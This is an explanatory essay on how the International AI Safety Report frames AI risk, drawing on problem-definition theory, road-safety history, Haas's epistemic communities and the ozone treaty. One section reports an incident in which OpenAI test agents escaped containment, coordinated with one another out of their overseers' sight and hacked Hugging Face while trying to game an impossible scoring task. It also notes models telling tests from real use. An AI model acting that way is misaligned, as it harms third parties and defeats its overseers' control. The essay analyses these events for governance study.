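# The International AI Safety Report and how governments define the problem of AI risk

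## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what is a problem definition?

The *International AI Safety Report* is a recurring scientific review of what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they bring, and how to manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for it in November 2023. Its main readers are the ministers and officials who have to decide what to do about AI, and its stated purpose is to give them a shared understanding of the subject.

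A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second edition that the writers have full discretion over the content and make no specific policy recommendations. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China and India, nominated members, but the United States is not on the list. Britain has a larger role than the other governments because its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a Montreal research institute where Bengio works, and the Crown owns the copyright.

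The editions so far are these:

| Date | Edition | Experts involved |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | 75 |
| January 2025 | First full report | 96 |
| October 2025 | First Key Update, on capabilities and their implications for risk | |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management | |
| February 2026 | Second full report | over 100 |

The Key Updates are short reports published between full editions. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion piece by the chair, Bengio, and the two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, argued that policymakers needed evidence sooner than a yearly report could supply it. In coding, for example, the writers estimated in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and the systems have gone well past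 that since.

The February 2026 report is the latest full edition. On 1 July 2026, the United Nations' own scientific panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs, released a preliminary report (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

### General-purpose AI and scientific assessment

"General-purpose AI" means AI models and systems that can do many kinds of task, unlike a chess program, which is built for one. A general-purpose system can summarise a contract, write computer code and draft a letter of condolence, though nobody built it specifically for any of these.

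Developers get this breadth from deep learning rather than from rules written by hand. They feed huge numbers of examples to a large network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford that, so governments have few developers of such systems to regulate.

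The International AI Safety Report applies the term broadly in places. It includes models that predict the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, because researchers can adapt those models to further tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. The same test excludes a model that a bank trains only to score loan applications, however much harm a bad score does. The choice of which models to cover therefore shapes the account of what is wrong with AI before anyone lists the risks.

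A *scientific assessment* is an organised expert review of existing research, written for policymakers. The experts judge how strong the evidence is and report how much of it policymakers can rely on, but they run no new experiments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produces the best-known assessments.

AI is hard to assess with this method because the evidence is so uneven. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which draws on work published before December 2025, finds robust empirical evidence of some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For risks from capabilities that systems do not yet have, it relies on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. This uneven evidence creates what the report calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in a measure that does not work or that does damage, but if it waits for conclusive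 data, the harm may come first. An assessment cannot remove the dilemma, but a government can use one to see which of its beliefs about AI are based on data and which are based on argument.

### The parts of a problem definition

Two ministers can accept every finding in the same assessment and still disagree about what the problem is. Political scientists study this kind of disagreement under the name "problem definition".

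Here, a *problem definition* means an account of what is wrong, what causes it, who is responsible, and what kind of remedy would fit.

Definitions matter first because governments have limited attention. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) draws on the political scientist John Kingdon, among others, to explain that governments face far more problems than they have time and money for, so only some get onto the agenda. To get onto it, a problem first needs a name. *The Problem of Policy Problems* (Peters, 2005), a review that builds on David Rochefort and Roger Cobb's work on the politics of problem definition, gives the example of child abuse. People had to think of it as a distinct thing, with a label, before anyone could bring it into politics and ask for a response.

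The label then determines which part of government handles the problem. Peters asks whether fertilising farmland in the American Midwest is a question of agricultural productivity or of environmental protection. It is plainly both, but an agriculture ministry and an environment ministry have different tools and allies, and whichever takes charge will tend to use the tools it has.

Peters also warns that a single label can hide differences between problems. "Water pollution", for example, covers both pollution from a single identifiable source, such as a pipe, which the US federal government regulates directly, and diffuse runoff, which it mostly does not regulate directly. "AI risk" is at least as broad. It covers both fraud with AI-generated voices and a system that nobody can switch off, and these may have no remedy in common.

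Causes are where most of the fighting happens. The standard source here is Stone's *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022), a reprint of an essay from 1989 by the political scientist Deborah Stone. A *causal story* is an account of how a harm came about, and it usually implies someone to blame. *Developing Causal Stories*, a section of an open textbook on public administration, summarises Stone's four kinds:

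- *Accidental*: fate or bad luck did it. Nobody is at fault for a hurricane.
- *Intentional*: someone knowingly caused the harm. Cigarette makers went on selling after they had evidence that cigarettes were harmful.
- *Mechanical*: the harm came through a device, or through people who carried out someone else's will automatically, like an official who applies a rule to the letter.
- *Inadvertent*: a well-meant policy had effects that nobody wanted. The American school law No Child Left Behind aimed to close achievement gaps, and it pushed schools into "teaching to the test" at the expense of art, history and music.

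One event can support more than one of these stories. In 2018 the state of Hawaii sent its residents a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Human error directly caused the false warning, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. Both accounts can be true. The first is a reason to retrain a worker, while the second is a reason to rebuild the system and ask who bought it.

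### Whose fault is a road death?

Road deaths are a good example because Americans have tried several definitions of the problem in turn. *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, a University of North Carolina fact sheet, follows the historian Peter Norton in dividing roughly the past century into four periods.

In the first two decades of the twentieth century, drivers took the blame when their cars hit pedestrians. From the 1920s, blame fell on reckless drivers, "jaywalkers" and badly designed roads. The response was engineering, enforcement and education, which included telling pedestrians that streets were for cars. In the 1960s, as deaths rose towards and then past 50,000 a year, reformers turned to the car itself, and seatbelts and airbags followed. From the 1980s, attention returned to the driver's responsibility, so the changes in what was blamed were not steady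 progress towards the true cause.

A government can also act on rival definitions at the same time. In 1964, 47,700 people died on American highways, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024). That March, President Lyndon Johnson ordered faster work to reduce accidents through the federal road programme. Highway officials urged the states to repair stretches with an unusual number of crashes, for example by widening lanes and installing guardrails. In the first year, 33 states scheduled 182 such projects, at a cost of nearly $42 million. In August, Johnson signed a law requiring passenger vehicles bought by the federal government to meet safety standards. The first standards included padded dashboards, seat belt anchorages and impact-absorbing steering wheels. The same deaths led to two policies within six months, one aimed at highway departments and the other at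 car makers.

The encyclopedia entry *Drinking and Driving* describes a school of thought that defines the problem more widely still, to include the institutions around the drunk driver, such as large suburban taverns with large car parks. On this view, a government should consider how easily people can get alcohol, and how cars and roadsides can be designed so that drivers' errors do less harm.

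| Main cause | Who has to act | Fitting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless drivers | Police, courts, schools | Enforcement and education |
| Dangerous roads | Highway agencies | Wider lanes, guardrails, lighting |
| Unsafe cars | Manufacturers | Seatbelts, airbags, padded dashboards |
| Institutions that mix drinking with driving | Alcohol and transport authorities | Less available alcohol, more forgiving vehicles and roadsides |

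All four rows can be true of a single crash. Suppose a man drives home drunk from a suburban tavern, misses an unlit curve, and is killed when he hits a steering column that could have been designed to let him survive. Researchers can work out how much each factor contributed, and their findings can affect who gets blamed. If better steering columns save many lives at little cost, the case for blaming drivers alone gets weaker. But no crash study can establish whose job it is to prevent the next crash, which depends on cost, fairness, and whom a government is able to compel.

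The AI case has the same gap between cause and responsibility. The International AI Safety Report assesses harms and causes, and reviews ways of managing risk and how well each one works. It does not tell governments which of these to require, or of whom. Formally, then, it supplies two of the four parts of a problem definition and some material for the other two.

In practice the separation may be less strict. The International AI Safety Report sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and each category implies a causal story. "Malicious use" implies that someone intended harm, while "malfunction" draws attention to whoever built the system.

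### What it would mean to settle the definition

The first definition of a policy problem is worth contesting because it tends to last. Peters takes this point from Donald Schön and Martin Rein, two theorists of how people frame policy disputes. They argue that the framing of an issue determines who takes part in the debate and who stands to win or lose, and that an issue is hard to reframe once people have framed it. Reframing does happen. Poverty, in Peters's example, has become "social exclusion", which covers behaviour as well as income. Still, an influential early account has an advantage over a better one that comes later, and the first editions of the AI report came out while many governments were still working out what they thought.

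Can a scientific report settle such a definition for many governments at once? The answer depends on what "settle" means, and the word needs a meaning that someone could check. Here is one. A report has settled the definition to the extent that three things recur in the texts that governments write themselves, such as laws, national strategies and summit declarations:

1. *The same categories.* Governments divide the subject up as the report's writers do, and mean the same things by the headings.
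2. *The same causes.* They trace each harm to the same source, whether that is a criminal, a faulty system or the sheer scale of deployment.
3. *The same exclusions.* They leave out of the AI problem what the writers leave out, or hand it to someone else.

Praise for the report does not count as evidence that a government defines the problem the same way. A government can welcome the report, cite it in a speech, and then legislate about something different. Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence, because a text can use the report's terms with different meanings. In the report, "systemic risks" are risks from the wide deployment of AI across society and the economy. The European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase for the large-scale harm that general-purpose models could cause.

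Exclusions may be the most telling of the three, because governments are unlikely to copy an omission merely out of courtesy. The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor. It drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves the dropped topics to other assessments, including the UN panel's, without denying that they are serious. Still, a government that puts copyright and bias at the centre of its AI law is working with a different definition of the problem.

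If the same categories, causes and exclusions turn up everywhere, this test shows that governments agree, but not that the report led them to agree. They may have drawn instead on the declaration they signed at Bletchley before Bengio's team started writing. Agreement is easier to look for than the report's influence, so it comes first.

The 2026 edition contains two short government texts on which to try the test, a foreword by a British minister and another by an Indian minister. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, writes mostly about trust, adoption and growth. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, ties AI safety to inclusion and asks for fair access to computing power and data. Vaishnaw also lists "concentration of power" among the impacts the edition reviews, although its table of contents has no section on that subject.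 Forewords are written as a courtesy and commit a government to very little, but neither minister uses the three categories that the report sets out a few pages later.

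## How does the report sort the risks, and where does the sorting fail?

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by how the harm comes about. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues use three categories. Malicious use is when someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, malfunctions are when the system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, and systemic risks are when the harm comes from wide deployment.

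Sorting risks by cause makes sense for governments, because a policy has to interrupt whatever produces the harm. Suppose a fraudster with a cloned voice tricks a pensioner out of £5,000, and a chatbot's bad tax advice costs a neighbour the same amount. The police can help only with the fraud. A list sorted by victim or by size of loss would hide that difference.

Each of the report's three categories uses a different criterion. Malicious use depends on what a person intended, malfunction on how a machine performed, and systemic risk on how widely people use the machine. A single event can therefore fit all three categories or none of them.

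### The story behind each category

The 2026 edition lists four risks under malicious use: criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Each implies an intentional causal story, in which someone causes harm deliberately. In a typical case, a fraudster imitates an executive's voice and gets an employee to transfer millions. The fraudster is to blame, and the obvious remedy is a police investigation.

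The police often cannot do much. Bengio and colleagues note that embarrassed victims hesitate to report such fraud. Fake content is also hard to trace to its maker, particularly when the maker used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. The public cannot easily protect itself either. In one study they cite, warning labels raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still missed them. Although the criminal is to blame, many of the remaining remedies fall to developers, who can restrict access to vetted users, block harmful outputs, or filter sexual content out of their training data.

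Malfunctions come in two kinds. Reliability problems are everyday failures such as invented facts, flawed code and misleading advice. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Because both are described as failures of the technology, attention turns to the developer, and the remedies are mostly technical: better training, testing before release, and monitoring afterwards.

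The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that these remedies lower failure rates, but not far enough for many high-stakes uses. Testing before release has become less dependable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. AI agents act with little supervision, which gives people less chance to step in before a mistake does damage.

Systemic risks can arise without anyone intending harm or any system malfunctioning. For example, a publisher saves a salary by replacing a junior copywriter with an AI system, but if every publisher does the same, young writers have nowhere to learn the trade. Stone would call this an inadvertent story. The evidence for it was slight when the 2026 edition came out. It showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The other systemic risk is to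 human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Early studies suggest that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage "automation bias", the habit of trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny.

No publisher in the copywriting example has done anything a court could punish. Responsibility falls to governments by default, and the fitting remedies are labour, education and social policy.

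### What entered and what left

The three headings date from the interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), and reappear in the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but their contents have changed.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation and manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; dual-use science | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
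| Malfunctions | Product functionality; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; global divide in AI research and development; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |
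| Also in the risk chapter | Cross-cutting technical and societal risk factors | Effect of open-weight models on risk | Nothing further |

The 2026 report adds only one new risk section, on human autonomy, and drops six. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues list four of the dropped sections, introducing them with "such as". The list is therefore accurate, but a reader who relied on it would not learn that the report also dropped the sections on market concentration and the global research divide.

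The space given to each category also changed. In the 2025 edition, systemic risks took up 39 of the 87 pages on the three categories (45%), and malicious use took up 26 (30%). In the 2026 edition, systemic risks take up 12 pages, just under a quarter, and malicious use again takes up 26, which is now half of the total.

The cuts also affect who looks responsible. Most of the lost topics lead back to ordinary business decisions by AI companies, such as whose work to train on, what personal data to collect and how much electricity to use. The effects on jobs and autonomy depend much more on what millions of employers and users do. The 2026 report presents a developer mainly as the maker of a tool that criminals abuse or that sometimes fails, and much less often as a company whose normal commercial success might be the problem.

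The report still discusses electricity in its chapter on capabilities, but as a possible limit on AI progress. The largest training runs of 2030 may need 4 to 16 gigawatts, enough for millions of American homes. The report concludes that a power shortage probably won't slow progress before the end of the decade, and it leaves the environmental effects to others.

The report's new section on autonomy overlaps with its older section on influence and manipulation. The older section is classed under malicious use, but it includes harms that nobody intends, such as dependence on AI. The autonomy section covers reliance on AI tools and "companion" apps. Tens of millions of people use these apps, and a small share of them show signs of increased loneliness. Someone who cannot stop talking to a chatbot could fit in either section, though classing the case as malicious use implies that someone is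 to blame.

### Why the 2026 edition is narrower

Bengio and colleagues say they concentrate on emerging risks mainly to divide the work with other assessments, such as the UN panel's, and because careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest.

They also cite the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments agreed that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. The governments also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so the declaration supports the wide scope of the earlier editions about as well as the narrow scope of this one.

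The argument from uncertainty depends on the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early and waiting for proof, which arises because AI systems improve faster than researchers can measure their effects. The 2025 edition is an example. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024, and before it was published in January, OpenAI released early test results for o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on hard tests of programming and reasoning. On one test, it made a breakthrough that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note warning that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments, and that policymakers would often have to weigh such advances without a large body of evidence.

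Developers face the dilemma as well. In 2025, several could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. Conclusive evidence would have required a novice to succeed, and the developers may never learn whether the safeguards were necessary.

The dilemma is a good reason to study poorly understood risks, but it is an odd basis for choosing the report's topics, because the better researchers understand a harm, the less reason there is to include it. A minister who reads only this report could remain unaware of the best-documented problems with AI.

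The report does not apply the rule consistently, either. Harm from AI-generated media is well documented, and many of the tools are free or cheap and require no technical skill. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. That harm deserves a government's attention, but neither thin evidence nor the technical frontier explains why it has a section and bias does not. Frontier progress might justify the section, because it keeps making fakes more convincing. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. But frontier progress also keeps raising the demand for electricity, and the report excludes environmental impacts.

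### A cyberattack that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The broadcaster KQED pointed out that OpenAI had told the agents to hack but had not told them to break into another company's servers.

The most detailed outside account is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

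A flaw in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible, and those agents were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and those agents were often unreliable. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. Their account is therefore much better evidence about the behavior of the agents they studied than about what anyone in charge at OpenAI knew.

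The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place in the International AI Safety Report's categories. The report lists cyberattacks under malicious use, but no person deliberately used an AI system to carry out this one. The only possible culprits are the agents, and a court cannot fine or imprison them. Restricting access to vetted users would not have helped, because the user was the developer.

Good defences, one remedy for malicious use, also apply here because they work against any attacker. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. But a policy that relies on defences makes the target pay for them. The California Attorney General's press release about the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public should not have to pay for protection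 against the company's unsafe experiments.

"Malfunction" fits better, since the agents behaved in unexpected and harmful ways. Under this category, OpenAI is responsible as the developer, and the remedy is to build agents that stay within their instructions and test environments that contain them. OpenAI's public response takes a similar approach. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson describing work on "misaligned model activity", including stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

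Even so, the case fits neither kind of malfunction, because one is for everyday errors and the other is for the worst case. "Reliability" covers invented facts and flawed code, whereas these agents organised hundreds of participants and carried out a difficult attack. "Loss of control" requires that nobody has a clear way to regain control, and Hugging Face shut the intrusion down. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. After July, that judgement holds only because the report defines loss of control so narrowly.

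The word "unexpected" is also doubtful. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The Iowa Attorney General's office, part of a coalition of states pressing OpenAI over the hack, blames a badly managed security test.

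The states' claims are allegations, and officials who are suing or pressing a company have good reason to blame its management. But the Axios account is harder to dismiss because it draws on OpenAI's own report. If the states are right, the causal story changes. California alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed and tested models without adequate safeguards, which resembles the intentional story about the cigarette makers, who did not want their customers to die either. The remedy would also change, to address the company's conduct as well as its models. Boone reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its business practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

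Systemic risk fits this case least well, because by definition it requires wide deployment and OpenAI was still testing these agents. But the company's defence implies a systemic problem. Its spokesperson told Boone that California was singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If that is true, an order against one company is not enough, and governments need rules for how all the major labs run tests of this kind.

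Bengio and colleagues note that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. They discuss this competitive pressure in the chapter on risk management, as an obstacle to dealing with risks. The interim report's risk chapter had a section on societal risk factors, but the risk chapters of later editions have no equivalent.

### Dobbe's objection

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, had described the underlying gap 17 months before the incident. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded to the 2025 edition from the standpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with hazards in software-based systems for decades. Its central claim, taken from the engineer Nancy Leveson, is that safety is a property of a whole arrangement of people, institutions and technology, so nobody can establish it by inspecting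 the AI model alone.

Dobbe accuses the report of confusing safety with reliability, which is a property of a single part of a system. A system can be safe even if one part is unreliable. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flights can still be safe because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather. A system can also be unsafe when every part works, and Dobbe's example is accurate facial recognition used by people who want to persecute a group. This example is a weaker criticism because the report already has a category for malicious use.

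The problem with the sorting is clearer in a case where nobody intends harm. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft discharge letters. One draft in 200 contains a wrong dose, as the developer said it would, and doctors catch the errors when they read the drafts. The hospital then cuts the reading time to 20 seconds a letter, and a patient takes the wrong dose. The model is no worse than it was a week earlier, and the quickest remedy would be to restore the reading time. Yet classifying this as a "reliability" problem implies that the remedy is a better model.

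Dobbe finds the same gap in the 2025 glossary, which defines a "system" as AI models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters, and leaves out the people who use it. Anyone who works from that definition will tend to look for remedies in the software and overlook staff training, work procedures and outright bans.

The 2025 edition also described malfunctions as harm that can arise even when users do not intend it. Dobbe asks why users' intentions should matter. Once a kind of failure is known, developers can foresee it, but ordinary users usually cannot. Calling the harm "unintended" may then shift responsibility from the company that could have prevented it to the user. The 2026 edition's definition uses "unexpected" instead, but does not specify who failed to expect the harm.

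Dobbe would have governments avoid general-purpose AI altogether for many safety-critical uses and build simpler systems that engineers can analyse. This is demanding, and easier to accept for air traffic control than for a hospital's letters. The approach is also hard to apply in an international assessment. A hundred experts cannot study the timetable of every hospital, but they can study the models of a few large developers, and a flaw in one of those models reaches every hospital that uses it. Studying models is therefore reasonable, as long as nobody assumes that a finding about a model shows whether its uses are safe.

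Bengio and colleagues write that the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and that a risk may cut across several of them. This fully answers the objection that the categories overlap, since a government can treat the July incident as both a cyberattack and a malfunction and use the remedies for each.

Filing an event under two headings does not answer Dobbe's complaint that a category is missing, because none of the three headings covers an organisation that manages a dangerous system badly. Some rival classifications have a separate heading for organisational failure. Dobbe also objected that the 2025 edition did not explain how complete its list of risks was or how the risks were chosen. The 2026 edition is better on this point because it gives reasons for its scope, although Bengio's foreword mentions "extensive consultation" without describing it.

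The report's chapter on risk management provides a stronger defence than the disclaimer does. Its title changed from "Technical approaches to risk management" in 2025 to "Risk management" in 2026, and the 2026 version has sections on institutional challenges, practices such as incident reporting, and society's ability to absorb shocks. The 2026 edition lists Dobbe as an informal reviewer, which suggests that the writers had heard the objection but does not prove that they changed the chapter because of it.

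The report treats organisations mostly as the parties who manage risks from criminals, faulty systems or mass adoption. But the attack on Hugging Face in July began in a test of a model for dangerous abilities, which is one of the practices the report lists for managing risk, so the organisation managing the risk was also its source. If a ministry bases a law on the report's three headings, the law will have categories for hackers and faulty models but no obvious one for a company that runs a safety test badly.

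## What is an epistemic community, and how can it change what states want?

A ministry that organises a law around an expert report's headings has let outsiders shape its idea of the problem. Many theories of international relations can't easily explain this influence, because they assume that governments already know their interests. The American political scientist Peter Haas argued that governments often don't know what they want on complicated technical subjects, and that experts can help them work it out.

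Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the essay that opens a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, calls such a group of experts an *epistemic community*. The term means a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Members may come from several disciplines and countries, and they need not be natural scientists. They share four things:

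- values, which give them a reason to act
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which results
- tests of validity, meaning criteria of their own for what counts as good evidence
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practical problems that they work on because they think people will be better off for it

Haas uses values and causal beliefs to separate epistemic communities from other groups that try to influence policy:

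| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| No shared values | Disciplines and professions | Legislators and government agencies |

Economists as a whole are a profession, but followers of John Maynard Keynes who apply the same ideas to the same policies could be an epistemic community. In disputes over whaling, Haas counts the whale scientists as an epistemic community, but not the industry's managers or the environmental lobby. If a new survey showed that a whale stock thought to be collapsing was in fact growing, and this undermined the scientists' causal beliefs, Haas would expect them to withdraw from the policy debate and the lobbyists to carry on. Few experts may be that scrupulous, but an outsider can check whether they are.

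Haas's theory requires the experts to agree and governments to act on what they agree about, but it does not require the experts to be right.

### From uncertainty to a lasting policy

The process starts with uncertainty. Officials may be unable to estimate what a policy will do, or its success may depend on what other countries choose. Without new advice, they tend to apply old rules. In the 1970s, Norway's oil ministry regulated offshore rigs with the safety rules it had earlier applied to tankers.

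Often only a crisis breaks such habits. In a crisis, leaders cannot easily tell who their allies will be or which strategy will keep them in power, so they can rely less on political calculation and turn to specialists.

The specialists then interpret the problem by explaining what causes it, how it connects with other problems, and what would probably follow from acting or doing nothing. They can also rule options out, so a minister may never hear about some of the possible policies. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

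A new explanation of cause and effect may lead a government to revise its view of its own interests. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) gives an example from world trade talks. Governments at first did not discuss services, such as banking or insurance, as a form of trade, and they thought that opening these markets was risky. A network of experts persuaded them that opening the markets would bring broad benefits, and services became part of the negotiations. This did not require a change in the balance of power between countries. One government's new policy can also change what other governments want, even if the experts never speak to those governments.

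Finally, some experts take jobs in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats. Their view becomes part of these institutions' routines, and later officials inherit it. Haas thinks this can sustain cooperation even after the states that first pushed for it have lost the power to compel others.

Expert influence does not always lead to cooperation. Experts who studied international commodity agreements came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed.

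### How would anyone know?

A minister's praise for experts is weak evidence of their influence. Haas notes that politicians also use experts to justify policies they already want and to spread the blame if a policy fails.

In Haas's method, a researcher first identifies the members of the network, uses their early publications, testimony and speeches to work out what they believed, and traces what they did and whom they met. To find out whether the experts made a difference, Haas proposes comparing the same officials or organisations before, during and after the period when the experts were active, and comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. The researcher should also identify other outcomes that were possible, and test other explanations for the one that occurred.

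The comparison between countries needs care because a rich country may have more atmospheric chemists than a poor one, but it may also have a stronger environmental movement and companies that can better afford new rules. Haas therefore wants the detailed tracing as well.

Few researchers have done all this work. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 books, chapters and articles that cited Haas's essay, but very few of them identified a community by its four shared beliefs. Most used the phrase loosely for any group of experts who advise on policy, so the term's popularity is not evidence that the theory is correct.

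### The ozone layer

Haas's best-known case is the treaty on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields life from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Haas's study of the case, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), draws on more than 35 interviews and on files from the US State Department and the UN Environment Programme.

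Detecting CFCs in the atmosphere was not enough to show that they were a problem. The independent scientist James Lovelock, who designed the equipment that detected them, assumed they were inert and harmless. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone.

For the next decade, the danger was mostly a prediction from models. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes take place in the stratosphere, and most models included 150 or fewer of them. The results also depended heavily on assumptions about industry. If emissions grew by 2.5% a year instead of 1.2%, the projected effects on public health were 90% greater. Trade ministers could not check such calculations. In May 1985, British scientists reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica.

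The community consisted of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers. A chart of its members, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Molina and Rowland, Robert Watson of NASA, Paul Crutzen of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Germany, and Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey. It also lists Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American side in the treaty talks.

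Members gathered information, gave it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. Haas concludes that their most important effect was on the United States and on DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. Once both supported controls, every other government and company had to deal with an American government that wanted a strict treaty and a leading manufacturer that had accepted limits. This applied even to a European minister who still doubted the models. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries were to halve their use of the main CFCs. In June 1990, 93 countries agreed to phase them out.

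The comparison between countries supports Haas up to a point. The United States, where many of the scientists worked, pressed for strict controls. Britain resisted, and it could hold back the whole European Community because the Community's committee on the subject worked by consensus. Having a CFC industry cannot explain the difference, because the largest producer was American. A group of British scientists published official reviews of the evidence in 1987 and 1988, and in March 1989 Britain and the other eleven members of the European Community backed a ban. By then, Britain had also faced two years of foreign pressure and bad publicity.

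Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts more weight on companies. Ozone depletion had a mainly technological solution, which gave power to the firms that could supply it. A company that expects to sell the replacement for a banned product has less reason to fight the ban. The scientists still mattered, since without their findings nobody would have needed a replacement. But the companies' role makes it harder to say how much of the treaty's strictness was due to the scientists.

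The membership list is also a weakness of the study. If Benedick, the chief American negotiator, belongs to the community, the community influenced the negotiations by definition. Haas needs to show that the science formed Benedick's views and that those views changed American policy. Ordinary politics also played a part. When Senator John Chafee asked at a 1987 hearing whether his ozone bills had helped the talks, Benedick agreed that they had.

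### Bretton Woods and the limits of agreement

Haas treats one case in the same issue of the journal as marking the limit of what experts can do. *A world economy restored* (Ikenberry, 1992) studies the postwar economic settlement that Britain and the United States reached at Bretton Woods in 1944. In Ikenberry's account, State Department officials at first wanted to rebuild an open trading system, while many in the British government wanted to protect employment and the empire's trade preferences.

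American power cannot fully explain the result, because it was compatible with several kinds of postwar economy. Ikenberry gives much of the credit to economists and officials in both governments who shared Keynes's ideas. They helped move the talks from trade, where the two sides were stuck, to money, where they could compromise.

Haas concludes that expert agreement worked only in areas removed from "the political whirl". Exchange rates were very important, but few voters followed them. Tariffs had organised defenders in both countries, who would have remained whatever theory the economists shared.

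How researchers interpret the case also depends heavily on where they start. Cross presents it as a case of experts persuading governments. Dunlop starts earlier and says that officials assembled the economists because they wanted guidance for a move away from unregulated free trade.

### What makes officials listen

Cross thinks researchers have paid too little attention to what happens inside these networks. Her main hypothesis is that a more cohesive community has more influence. She judges cohesion by how members are selected and trained, the frequency and quality of their meetings, and how much they share professional norms and a culture.

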